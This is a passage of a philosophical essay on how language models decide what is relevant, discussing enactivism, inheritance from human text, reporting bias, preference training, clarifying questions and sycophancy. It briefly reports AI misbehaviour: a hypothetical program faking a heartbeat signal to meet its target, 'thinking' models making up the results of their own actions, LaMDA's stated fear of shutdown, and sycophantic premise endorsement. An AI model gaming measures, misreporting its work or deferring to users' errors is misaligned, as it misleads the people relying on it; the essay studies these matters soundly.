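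The model fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts it at risk and its standard of success comes from outside. During training, this standard is a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model can often find its own mistakes when asked, but otherwise never notices them. This is the weakest part of their case, since they also note that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. However, a model that checked all its work would still fail their condition, because it would be checking against a standard it had not set.

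Barandiaran and Almendros think models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A hospital patient may benefit from a nurse's care without being the one who acts, and a model that only responds to prompts is in a similar position. But each piece of text a model writes becomes part of its next input, so it has some influence over what it writes next. Developers can increase this influence by adding memory, planning and tools. They compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Since they regard all three conditions as necessary, adding more memory or tools would not make the model an agent.

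These critics think that models do many tasks very well. They call a model's output purpose-structured, because the purposes of the people who wrote the training text shaped it, and purpose-bounded, because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. They describe the whole system as a library that talks. They also make a strong version of the origin claim, writing that ChatGPT has no way of organising its tokens around mothers, mice or forests except the one it gets from the traces people left in texts.

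The paper also connects this with derived significance. Signs get their meaning from people, and a model gets its meaning from those signs. The meaning of what it writes is therefore second-hand, and when it reasons from its own output, the meaning of the result is third-hand.

### The body and the internet as records

In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) compares the internet, which he regards as a corpus of human language, with our bodies, which he calls "an active record of who died and who thrived". Hunger, worry and the urge to call a friend in need are hard to ignore because organisms that could easily override such signals, or whose signals were wrong, did not survive. To turn such a signal off, an organism normally has to change something in the world.

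A record of what people wrote differs from this, partly because people choose what to write and leave out what seems too obvious to mention. A false statement can also stay on a web page for years without harming the page, whereas animals that ignored thirst left few descendants. But writing also covers things like contracts, tyres and car washes, which had no bearing on the survival of any animal's ancestors. Neither the bacterium nor the model worked out for itself what to respond to, but what the bacterium inherited concerns its own survival, while what the model inherited concerns other people's affairs.

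Spivak thinks that present computers do not care, and he illustrates the danger with a computer in charge of a patient. If its instructions define success as detecting a heartbeat, the computer could install a device that makes the sound of a heartbeat, and the patient could die while the measurement stayed perfect. Someone who cared about the patient would see that the measurement no longer meant anything and would rush to check on the patient. This is a good case against a program that is given only a target. It is less clear what it shows about a language model, because the model's training text contains a great deal about why people listen for a heartbeat. Such a model might well recognise that the device was a fraud, but it is less certain that it would act on that.

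### Tracking what is relevant to someone else

Enactivists use "relevance" both for what matters to an organism and for what bears on a task, and their argument looks stronger than it is if the two aren't separated. A program could correctly predict which chemicals a bacterium will swim towards, even though it doesn't need sugar and would lose nothing if every bacterium starved. The bacterium's needs determine which predictions are correct. Similarly, a model can pick out the facts that bear on washing a car when someone else needs the car clean.

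The argument from precariousness therefore supports a claim about where relevance first came from. If no being had ever needed anything, nothing would have mattered to anyone, and there would have been no tasks for facts to be relevant to. A language model has no needs, so it could not have been the first source of relevance. This is compatible with the sufficiency claim, which concerns familiar tasks. A model's lack of needs may be more of a problem where people have not yet worked out what they need, because the model has no needs of its own to consult.

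Computationalists, who regard thinking as a form of information processing, would dispute even the claim about sources. On their view, someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has drawn an inference from a representation of the world, and a language model can draw the same inference. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that models easily count as agents by this standard. Some computationalists go further and claim that every physical process is a computation. A living cell would then be a computation too, and a program could in principle have whatever a cell has.

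Jaeger answers that this confuses simulating a process with being one. Alan Turing's theory of computation described what a person does when calculating by rote, not how physics works. A computer can simulate a starving cell without being harmed itself. A review of the 2024 paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that the paper relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information, which might solve the problem of relevance after all. Henrique Goncalves, in a 2025 dissertation, questions the common assumption that enactivism is incompatible with functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays.

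The computationalists may be right that being alive is a computation, but it doesn't follow that a language model carries out that computation. Predicting the next token looks very unlike repairing a cell membrane. If they are right, some machine could have needs, but that doesn't show that any existing model does.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Engineers might instead build a machine with conditions it has to maintain. Varela left room for this, since he wanted a definition of life that would also cover living systems people might one day create. In the 1970s he and his colleagues simulated a very simple one on a two-dimensional grid. Catalysts turned particles of raw material into links, the links joined into chains, and the chains decayed. Sometimes a chain closed into a loop that held the catalysts in, and when a piece of the loop decayed, new links could fill the gap. Varela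 discussed another simple grid-like program in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automaton* (1988). He wrote there that a system's history of interaction with its environment determines what is relevant for it, provided the system is a self-sustaining network of processes. By 1997 he was more guarded, and said that simulations could help a theory of life but could not recreate life itself.

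Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production but denies that this would give it anything to lose, because people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how it performs. A program with real needs would have to build its own hardware for its own ends. If general intelligence ever comes, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. Barandiaran and Almendros give a less demanding account of the source of norms. They think a person's habits can sustain an identity with norms of its own, beyond those of metabolism, as when someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right. A machine might then need a self-sustaining network of habits rather than a chemistry. In *Organismically-inspired robotics* (2003), Di Paolo took up homeostatic adaptation for robots, in which a system adjusts itself to keep its internal conditions within bounds.

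Spivak bets that people will build machines that care, which he calls "careputers". He imagines an AI that is responsible for the servers it runs on and would lose its weights forever if it failed. He doubts that even excellent tracking of the servers' health would be enough. Their decline would have to bother the AI, and repairing them would have to be an easier way to stop the bother than ignoring it or working around it. He says he does not know how to specify this and suspects that it is the hard part.

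Even if a machine could be given something to lose, it might not get much better at judging what is relevant. Dennett's first robot needed its spare battery, but this need did not help it work out that the bomb would come along on the wagon. An enactivist could object that the robot got this need from its designers and did not produce itself, but it is hard to see how making its own parts would have improved the inference. A machine's own needs might also be quite unlike those of the people who use it. An AI that had to keep its servers running would have good reason to attend to heat, power cuts and failing disks, but no new reason to notice that the car has to be at the car wash.

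## The view that models inherit relevance from human text

A model could learn to mention that the car has to be at the car wash without wanting a clean car. It could learn this by predicting text, because writers have already chosen what to mention. Someone reporting a road accident, for example, usually gives the speed of the cars and leaves out what was on the radio.

### How prediction teaches what writers mention

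Suppose that many texts contain a sentence like "A man in a blue shirt came in with chest pain." The writer goes on to his heart in 90% of them, to his medical history in 9% and to his shirt in 1%. (The numbers are invented, and a real model predicts tokens rather than topics.) During pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what came next. The average penalty is the model's loss, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model's probabilities match the writers' rates, its average loss is

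−(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.36 nats.

A model that gives each of the three continuations a probability of 1/3 has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. A model that swapped the rates for the heart and the shirt would have a much higher loss, about 4.36 nats. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' own rates.

Training rewards the model for closing the 0.74-nat gap between treating the continuations alike and matching the writers. On average, each adjustment moves a continuation's score in proportion to the writers' rate for that continuation minus the model's probability. For a model that starts by giving each continuation a probability of 1/3, the push is 0.57 upwards for the heart, 0.24 downwards for the history and 0.32 downwards for the shirt. The average push is zero once the probabilities match the rates. The model then rarely continues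 with the shirt, without having been told that shirts are irrelevant to chest pain.

The rates depend on the context. If the man in the blue shirt appears in a police appeal for a missing person, the writer may well say more about the shirt and nothing about his heart. To keep its loss low in both cases, a model has to use the surrounding text to tell a hospital note from a police appeal. This is a version of what Wheeler called the inter-context problem. Training on prediction steadily pushes a model to get better at it, at least for the kinds of context that people have written about.

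### What attention measures

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

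Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the length of each key. To update a token, the model compares its query with the key of each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score called the dot product. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

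Suppose the model is about to continue the hospital sentence, and after the division the scores are 4 for "pain", 2 for "man" and 0 for "shirt". If we ignore the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Most of what the model passes on to its next step then comes from "pain".

Training shapes the queries and keys only by lowering the loss, so an attention weight tends to be large where drawing on a token has helped with prediction. A large weight does not necessarily show that the token matters to the model. Often the help is only grammatical. In "The keys to the old cabinet were", the word "keys" helps to predict "were" because it is plural, regardless of why anyone needs the keys. The weights also have to add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when nothing in the text matters to anyone.

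An attention weight is an imperfect guide even to a token's usefulness. If the token's value vector is close to zero, a large weight on it changes the output very little. Models also run many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head learns its own way of comparing tokens. No single weight therefore measures how relevant a word is, and none of them measures significance.

Shakeri, who interprets transformers through Heidegger, grants that attention can pick out relevant features without the endless regress of rules that Dreyfus described. He objects that attention computes relevance through dot products instead of caring about it. This describes the formula correctly and is compatible with the inheritance view. If the writers cared about the man with chest pain, the model can learn what they mentioned without caring about him itself.

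### What writers leave out

A model that learns from what people mention might miss what they take for granted. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they counted 2,843,529 uses of "murdered" and 725,034 of "breathed". Writers described people as late about 15 times as often as on time. Knowledge entered by hand can be skewed in the same way. According to Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its data from that period were.

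Gordon and Van Durme explain the gap partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more. They add that people prefer to write about what interests them. A report on forest fires in California will mention the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the chipmunks. People leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

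Reporting bias is a much bigger problem for learning how common things are than for learning what is relevant. A program that estimated how often things happen from how often text mentions them would rank murder as more common than breathing. But a writer who reports a murder and leaves out the breathing has usually judged correctly what readers need to know, and according to the inheritance view, models pick up this judgment.

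The bias does harm when the answer depends on a fact that nobody bothers to state. One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples is that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour over time. Logicians had to write frame axioms for such facts, but people leave them out because every reader assumes them. People probably also leave out the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

However, text also implies facts that it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, someone who complains about sitting in the car while the brushes went round implies that the car was in a car wash. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs should look for sentences like these. A language model doesn't have to look for them, because it has to predict the words of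 every sentence.

More recent measurements show that the traces are not always enough. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned images. People seldom mention in a caption that the cat is to the left of the dog, how many people are in the picture, what is missing from it or what will happen next. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, actually described a spatial relation, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

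The models Kamath and colleagues tested did badly on questions about space, time, negation and counting. Those with openly available weights scored on average 54 points lower than people. To find out whether scale would help, they compared 32 versions of one model family that differed in size and training data. More computing power did not improve answers about space or time, and it helped very slightly with negation. It improved counting so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

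Asking people for the missing information worked better. When annotators captioned 100 images under ordinary instructions, they mentioned what was absent in 2 captions and what came before or after in 2. With instructions to include these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Further training on data rich in counting raised one model's counting score to 54.4%, a real but small improvement over the 50.7% it reached after the same amount of ordinary data.

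Captions are probably a harsh test for the inheritance view. Kamath and colleagues point out that a caption writer usually has no particular question to answer, and so has no reason to mention that the cat is on the left. Much other text does answer questions or give instructions, such as driving directions that include left and right turns, or recipes that list what to do first. A model trained on all kinds of text should therefore have far more to learn from than one trained on captions. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model whose training data is not public, scored about 97% on the questions about space and time, but only 64.7% on those about negation.

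Some mistakes that look like reporting bias may have another cause. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question, with instructions to reason in a set order. With those instructions alone, the model answered "drive" in all 100 trials, and every answer mentioned that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts from a working product, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials for one prompt and 6 of 20 for the other.

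In the condition with 6 correct answers, 7 answers mentioned the need for the car, but only 2 of those also recommended driving. The test was small, covered one model, and identified these mentions by matching patterns in the text, which can go wrong. Still, Sonnet 4.6 had evidently learned that the car is needed, a fact people supposedly leave out of their writing. Whether this fact affected the answer varied with the prompt, and more text about car washes would not necessarily change that.

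### Inheriting values

People who hold the inheritance view disagree about what human writers pass on to models. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that models absorb the values of the people who wrote the text, and that these values filter what the models consider. By values he means systematic preferences, moral or not.

Heylighen's account starts with what Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called vicarious selectors. Natural selection removes animals that eat poison by killing them. A bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. The taste is "vicarious" because it stands in for natural selection. Taste can mislead, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but animals whose senses systematically mislead them tend to die out. More complex animals have additional selectors. Pain makes an animal pull back from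 a thorn, and an animal that can foresee the pain avoids the bush. According to Heylighen, selectors like these direct perception towards dangers and opportunities and away from most of the background.

Heylighen thinks any intelligent system needs such filters because it can't examine every possibility. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves a turn, has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. In his example for language models, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to compare. In his view, models sidestep the frame problem, without necessarily solving it, by considering only the next few steps and choosing among the continuations that experience has made plausible. What counts as plausible depends on the values that guided the writers of the text they learned from.

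Comparing whole answers is hopeless because there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones, but avoiding that comparison doesn't explain why a model's answers are good. A program that scores all 10,000 words at each of 500 steps needs only 5 million scores, and a program that picks every word at random needs none but writes nonsense. The quality of the answers has to come from the learned probabilities, as in the example of the man with chest pain. Heylighen also describes attention as finding the most relevant earlier words, which is accurate if "relevant" means useful for predicting what comes next.

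Heylighen's broad sense of "values" causes more problems. He argues that writers mostly defend what their readers find acceptable, so a model will complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. For the same reason, he thinks a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. But knowing what is relevant to a task is different from knowing whether to do it. Readers can learn from a crime novel what a poisoner has to consider, even if its author condemns the poisoner. Heylighen himself wants models trained further to refuse harmful requests, which would hardly be necessary if the filters that select relevant facts also excluded every harmful use of them.

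Heylighen does not think that the values become the model's own. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore it. Its goals come from its users. He therefore says that models have acquired preferences but no inherent values. A model can favour the heart over the shirt even if the man's survival has no intrinsic significance for it. Heylighen agrees with the enactivists that things can have this kind of significance only for a living system that maintains itself, but he sees no reason why a filter should work only for the being that originally needed it.

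### Inheriting patterns

A model might not need to absorb anyone's values if people in similar situations tend to write similar things. Durt, Froese and Fuchs take a position closer to this in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (2023). They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, a survey question about strange or unfamiliar experiences during the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had felt more anxious and had intrusive thoughts about the virus, an answer that could easily have come from a human respondent. GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic, but these are the sort of things people mention when asked about one.

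Durt and colleagues explain this by how people use language. A speaker often starts a sentence without knowing exactly how it will end, and each word narrows down what can follow. Familiar phrases help people think and feel, as well as report what they have already thought. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that has taken the shape of the hands inside it and now guides the next hand, and a model's output to an empty glove moving under electronic control.

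They conclude that models capture the "statistical contours" of human sense-making, but only partly and with distortions. Most language use is never written down, and readers supply much of the context that a text leaves out. But in reply to Dreyfus, they grant that models seem to know, in a practical sense of "know", which facts are relevant in many situations.

If models learn patterns of use, what people write often influences them heavily, and it may not be what matters. Durt and colleagues warn that models therefore favour clichés. When asked what it was afraid of, Google's LaMDA described a very deep fear of being shut down, which a Google engineer took as a sign of feeling. Durt and colleagues trace the reply to a stock idea in fiction, best known from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it.

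The frequencies can also mislead about serious matters, such as the dangers of travel. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes came up more than twice as often in Gordon and Van Durme's web text.

A language model does not have to make this mistake, because it learns what people write in a given context, not just what they write overall. Text about deaths per mile is much more likely to discuss motorcycles. This answers only part of the objection, because the model is still trained to match what writers do in that context, even when they are wrong about what matters. In the chest-pain example, suppose the man's medical history should decide his treatment. The model with the lowest possible loss would still continue with the history only 9% of the time, because that is how often writers did.

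The car-wash question may be a case of this. In *The Model Says Walk*, the six models that favoured "walk" gave it between roughly nine and a million times the probability of "drive", based on their average scores across six phrasings. Advice on how to travel 100 metres is presumably almost always to walk. The models apparently followed this pattern even though the car had to be at the car wash.

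### Inheriting meaning

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) call a model's apparent grasp of meaning "an inheritance from the human authors" and add that inheriting something is different from possessing it. This inheritance is more basic than that of values or patterns. It concerns the symbol grounding problem, which is how words come to be about things in the world. People who write about snow have seen and touched it, or have learned about it from others who did, and they can be asked to justify what they say. A model works only with their text. In their view, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that it is.

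They also define success formally. Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people find in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains no claim that the sources don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy. So did a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that gave a user help with programming. Its advice may have been correct, but nothing in the company's support material covered it.

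This definition doesn't test whether an answer is relevant. An empty answer passes, because the empty set is a subset of every set. An answer about the man with chest pain also passes if it mentions only his blue shirt, as long as his notes record the shirt. Floridi and colleagues allow that a sound answer may be incomplete, but judging relevance requires choosing among supported claims. Relevance plays a part in the Klarna case, but only because Floridi and colleagues had already decided that the right answer was about Klarna's services.

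In their view, giving models images or sensor data would not change much, because people still made these representations with their devices. This argument is less convincing for relevance than for meaning. People choose where to put a camera, but a camera that runs all night in a forest also records many things that nobody thought worth mentioning. A model that learned from such recordings which sounds come before a storm would depend less on a writer's judgment than one that learned this from a weather report. The origin claim is much stronger for models trained mainly on text.

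The three accounts also lead to different expectations about unfamiliar cases. Heylighen says that the filters models learn are good enough for most common situations that people have written about. Floridi and colleagues expect borrowed patterns to work where the text on a subject is accurate, consistent and plentiful, and to fail more or less gradually elsewhere. Durt and colleagues compare a model's output to a collage, in which old pieces can form a new picture. They expect this recombination to produce both inventions and plausible falsehoods.

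## The view that users and raters supply what matters

Writers can be wrong about what matters, as in the example of the man with chest pain, and a model that only matched them would be wrong too. Developers can correct this by having people rate the model's answers, and users can do so by saying what they need. Some people who hold the inheritance view give raters and users a large role. Heylighen, for example, says that a model's goals come from its users.

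### How preferences become scores

Preference training often uses a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. Developers fit it to raters' choices between pairs of answers. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the reward model's probability that a rater will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose answer A asks about the man's medical history and scores 2.0, while answer B discusses only his heart and scores 0.6. The difference is 1.4, so the probability that a rater prefers A is about 0.80. If a rater does choose A, the penalty is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is about 1.62, and training pushes the scores towards each other four times as hard as it would otherwise have pushed them apart. Over many raters, the scores settle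 where the probability matches the share of raters who prefer A.

The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and apply the same formula to the language model's own probabilities.)

The formula reflects how often raters prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a short recipe to a longer one that warns about nuts. The short recipe scores about 1.4 points higher, whether the other 20% just like detail or have an allergy that could kill them. Johnson (2026) makes a related complaint in *Measuring the Machine*, that OpenAI collapsed raters' diverse judgments into a single "win rate" against GPT-3 when it reported results for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences.

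Preference training teaches a model the concerns that raters share, to the extent that those concerns affect which of two answers they choose. Raters usually don't need the answer themselves, so someone comparing two replies about chest pain is guessing what a person with chest pain would want to know. The developer normally gives raters instructions about what to look for, and these matter even more when another model does the rating.

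### What a request leaves open

A user can be much more specific than a rater, but people rarely say everything they want. Suppose a student tells an agent at eleven at night, "Tidy up my thesis folder, I have to hand it in at nine tomorrow." The agent is a language model with tools for carrying out a task in many steps, and it can open, move and delete files. The folder contains three versions of the thesis, a subfolder of figures, some interview recordings, a submission form and a few holiday photographs.

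Her request makes clear which folder she means and when she needs it. The agent can check the file dates, which suggest which version is the latest. But she hasn't said whether tidying includes deleting, or whether the agent may move the figures, which could break the links in the thesis. To decide, the agent has to rely on what it has learned about people and deadlines. Someone about to hand in a thesis would rather have a messy folder than lose a draft, and a mistake made at midnight is hard to fix by nine. If her supervisor has asked her to hand in an older version, the folder may not show it, and the agent would have to ask.

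The student supplies the goal, but her request is one sentence long, so most of the judgments about which facts matter for the job still come from the agent's training.

Real requests have similar gaps. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches for sources and writes a report. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final question included information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope, such as a time period or a population.

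Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. When a question lacked its scope or technical terms, the agents' reports generally met the needs behind the original question less well, though their citations supported their claims about as often. The agents' searches also contained a smaller share of words from the user's question and, in most cases, a larger share of words that were not in the question, the earlier searches or the documents found. Wen and colleagues suggest that these words came from what the agents had learned in training. This fits the view that agents use inherited background to fill gaps in a request, but the evidence is indirect.

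### Whether models ask

The agents in that study mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access rights for a folder. Each task had one complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and working context), for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%.

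When the goal was missing, the agents finished the task only 13.8% of the time. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% of the time, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they kept to the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both finished the task and kept to the constraints. This result looks worse than it is, because nobody had told the agents the rules, and Huang and colleagues had supplied tools that made the rules easy to break. The researchers did not test people on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many of the rules an ordinary employee would have guessed. Still, the agents did not get these limits from what they had learned from human text.

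The agents also didn't often ask for information or permission. On the incomplete versions, they did so in about 9 to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that every run with a question would have gone as well as the same system's runs with complete instructions. The success rate would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. This makes sense because an agent can hardly start without a goal. A task with a missing constraint looks complete, so the student's agent might delete her old drafts without seeing a reason to ask.

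Developers can train models to ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. But in *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, further questions often didn't improve the results or made them worse, partly because the answers added irrelevant information. *LHAW* (2026) found that models asked both too much and too little on long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

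Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling models to ask questions was not enough, because the models then asked about everything or asked vague questions. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. This is a sensible measure of a question's relevance, but it requires a known correct answer, and nobody has one for the student's folder. An agent needs some idea of what matters to her before she says so, or it can't tell that deletion is worth asking about and alphabetical order isn't. Users can therefore correct a model's inherited sense of relevance but not replace it.

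### Pursuing a given goal

Even a clear goal helps only if the model acts on it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the abilities they have for the goals they receive. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

One of Everitt and colleagues' tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so measuring several times gave a better estimate. In an invented example, random choices give a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and a model that could reach 17.4 cm by measuring as well as it can actually reaches 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. To estimate what a model could do, they tested it on each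 part of the task separately, then simulated the result of doing every part just as well in the full task. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it uses its full ability.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then used the figures it had. In a further test, Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

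Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness on some tasks, though presumably nothing was at stake for them there either. Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn may therefore not explain why models fell short on other tasks. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. In that case the models were serving the concerns of developers and raters instead of the user's. The tests date from spring 2025, used only toy blocks and left out "thinking" models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

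### When the user is wrong about what matters

Users can also be mistaken about what is relevant. Someone might write, "The car wash is only 50 metres away, so the only question is whether I can be bothered to walk." A model that responds by praising walking has accepted the user's view of what is relevant and missed that the car has to be there to be washed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls this "premise endorsement", which means building on a user's flawed assumption or framing instead of questioning it. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what users believe or want to hear at the expense of sound judgment.

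Significance and relevance are different. The user decides whether a clean car is worth having, and the student decides what she wants from her folder. But once the goal is fixed, whether a fact is relevant to it depends on how the world works, and the user has no special authority over that. A sycophantic model defers to the user on relevance as well as significance.

How much models defer to a user's mistake depends on how the user presents it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions lowered models' performance on a set of exercises by 7% or 11%, depending on the wording. When the suggestion came with a wrong justification that another model had produced, performance fell by 34%. In medicine, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models went along with false information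 up to 100% of the time when users insisted on it.

Sycophancy can also affect which features of a situation a model mentions. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes comparisons of models with human commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The commenters often pointed out what the person had done wrong, while models tended to offer sympathy without mentioning it.

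Preference training is a likely cause of sycophancy. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people in earlier experiments trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If raters react the same way, agreeable answers will win more comparisons and get higher scores.

However, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to users as one case of how models revise their answers in response to anything in the prompt. When a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contrary claim from a seemingly reliable source, models followed the source more often than the user. This suggests that their deference isn't simply a tendency to please users. The link to in-context updating also makes sycophancy harder to remove, because a model that gave less weight to its prompt might also overlook correct information from the user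 about what she needs.

### The reader's part

Raters and the user who writes the prompt both act before a model answers. A different proposal is that significance comes afterwards, when somebody reads the answer and uses it.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, start from the enactivist view that in conversation two people each bring their own needs and norms, and neither fully controls what the exchange comes to mean. A language model has no needs or norms of its own, so the human must take up the whole meaning of the exchange alone. They call this "susceptive sense-making", from the Latin *suscipere*, to take up.

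Cuffari and colleagues suggest that the more smoothly a conversation with a model goes, the more interpretive work the human is doing. They cite a study of early ChatGPT conversations in which users announced that they were about to send files, and the model produced a long, useless answer before the files arrived. Users learned to write prompts that would prevent this. But a better model could learn to wait, which would save users work without giving the model any stake in the conversation. How much work users do is therefore weak evidence for the claim that only the human gives the exchange its meaning.

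Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language. He follows Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment others can challenge. A model takes on no commitments, so its text is only a candidate for an assertion until a person accepts or rejects it. In Fenoglio's view, only people enforce standards of correctness and relevance and answer for the consequences, and a text that no human reads has no standing in communication. He thinks more capable models would not change this.

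Some AI researchers want to build systems that learn to predict the world and discard details irrelevant to the prediction. Fenoglio replies that a designer, by setting the task, has already determined what counts as relevant to it, whereas participants in human practices can dispute and revise what counts as relevant.

A reader's acceptance doesn't determine which facts are relevant, no matter who set the task. If a user wants to wash their car and accepts a model's advice to walk to the car wash, they will still arrive without the car. Fenoglio could answer that standards of correctness belong to a shared practice rather than to any single reader. That position is better, but it leaves less for the individual reader to complete.

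### Agents that nobody is reading

The reader's role also seems smaller when an agent works for hours on its own. It may choose files, read error messages, write notes to itself and act on them before a person sees any of this text. If the text has no significance until someone reads it, it is hard to see how it could already have guided so much of the agent's work.

Fenoglio replies that removing people from one stage only postpones human interpretation to a later one. People still set the goal, the permissions and the conditions for stopping, and they answer for the result, even when an agent goes beyond what they intended. He grants that messages between machines can have effects without a reader, but denies that they count as communication. If no human were ever involved, he says, the system would only be processing signals.

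This works as a reply about responsibility. It also protects the theory from any evidence about what agents do. Fenoglio intends this, since he holds that no behaviour could show that a system has standing. But the reply relies heavily on the people who set the task, which makes the later reader less important. Suppose the student's agent deletes the only good draft while she is asleep. The loss matters at once, because she needs the draft in the morning, and it would matter just as much if she never read the agent's log.

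## The view that humans inherit relevance too

The student who needs her draft in the morning learned what matters in a thesis from supervisors, older students and the theses in the library. She learned from them that examiners look for numbered figures and a complete list of references, and she may never have asked why. If people take so many of their judgments of relevance from others, it seems unfair to criticize a language model for doing the same.

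### The parity argument

The argument behind this thought is the parity argument. It has five steps:

1. People learn much of what they treat as relevant from other people, often without learning why it is relevant.
2. Nobody thinks a person's judgment of relevance is defective merely because the person learned it from others.
3. So coming from others is not in itself a defect in a judgment of relevance.
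4. Language models learned their judgments of relevance from people.
5. So this origin alone does not show that a model's judgments are defective.

The conclusion counts only against the view that second-hand relevance is bad because it is second-hand. Haugeland and the enactivists could accept all five steps and still object that nothing matters to the machine.

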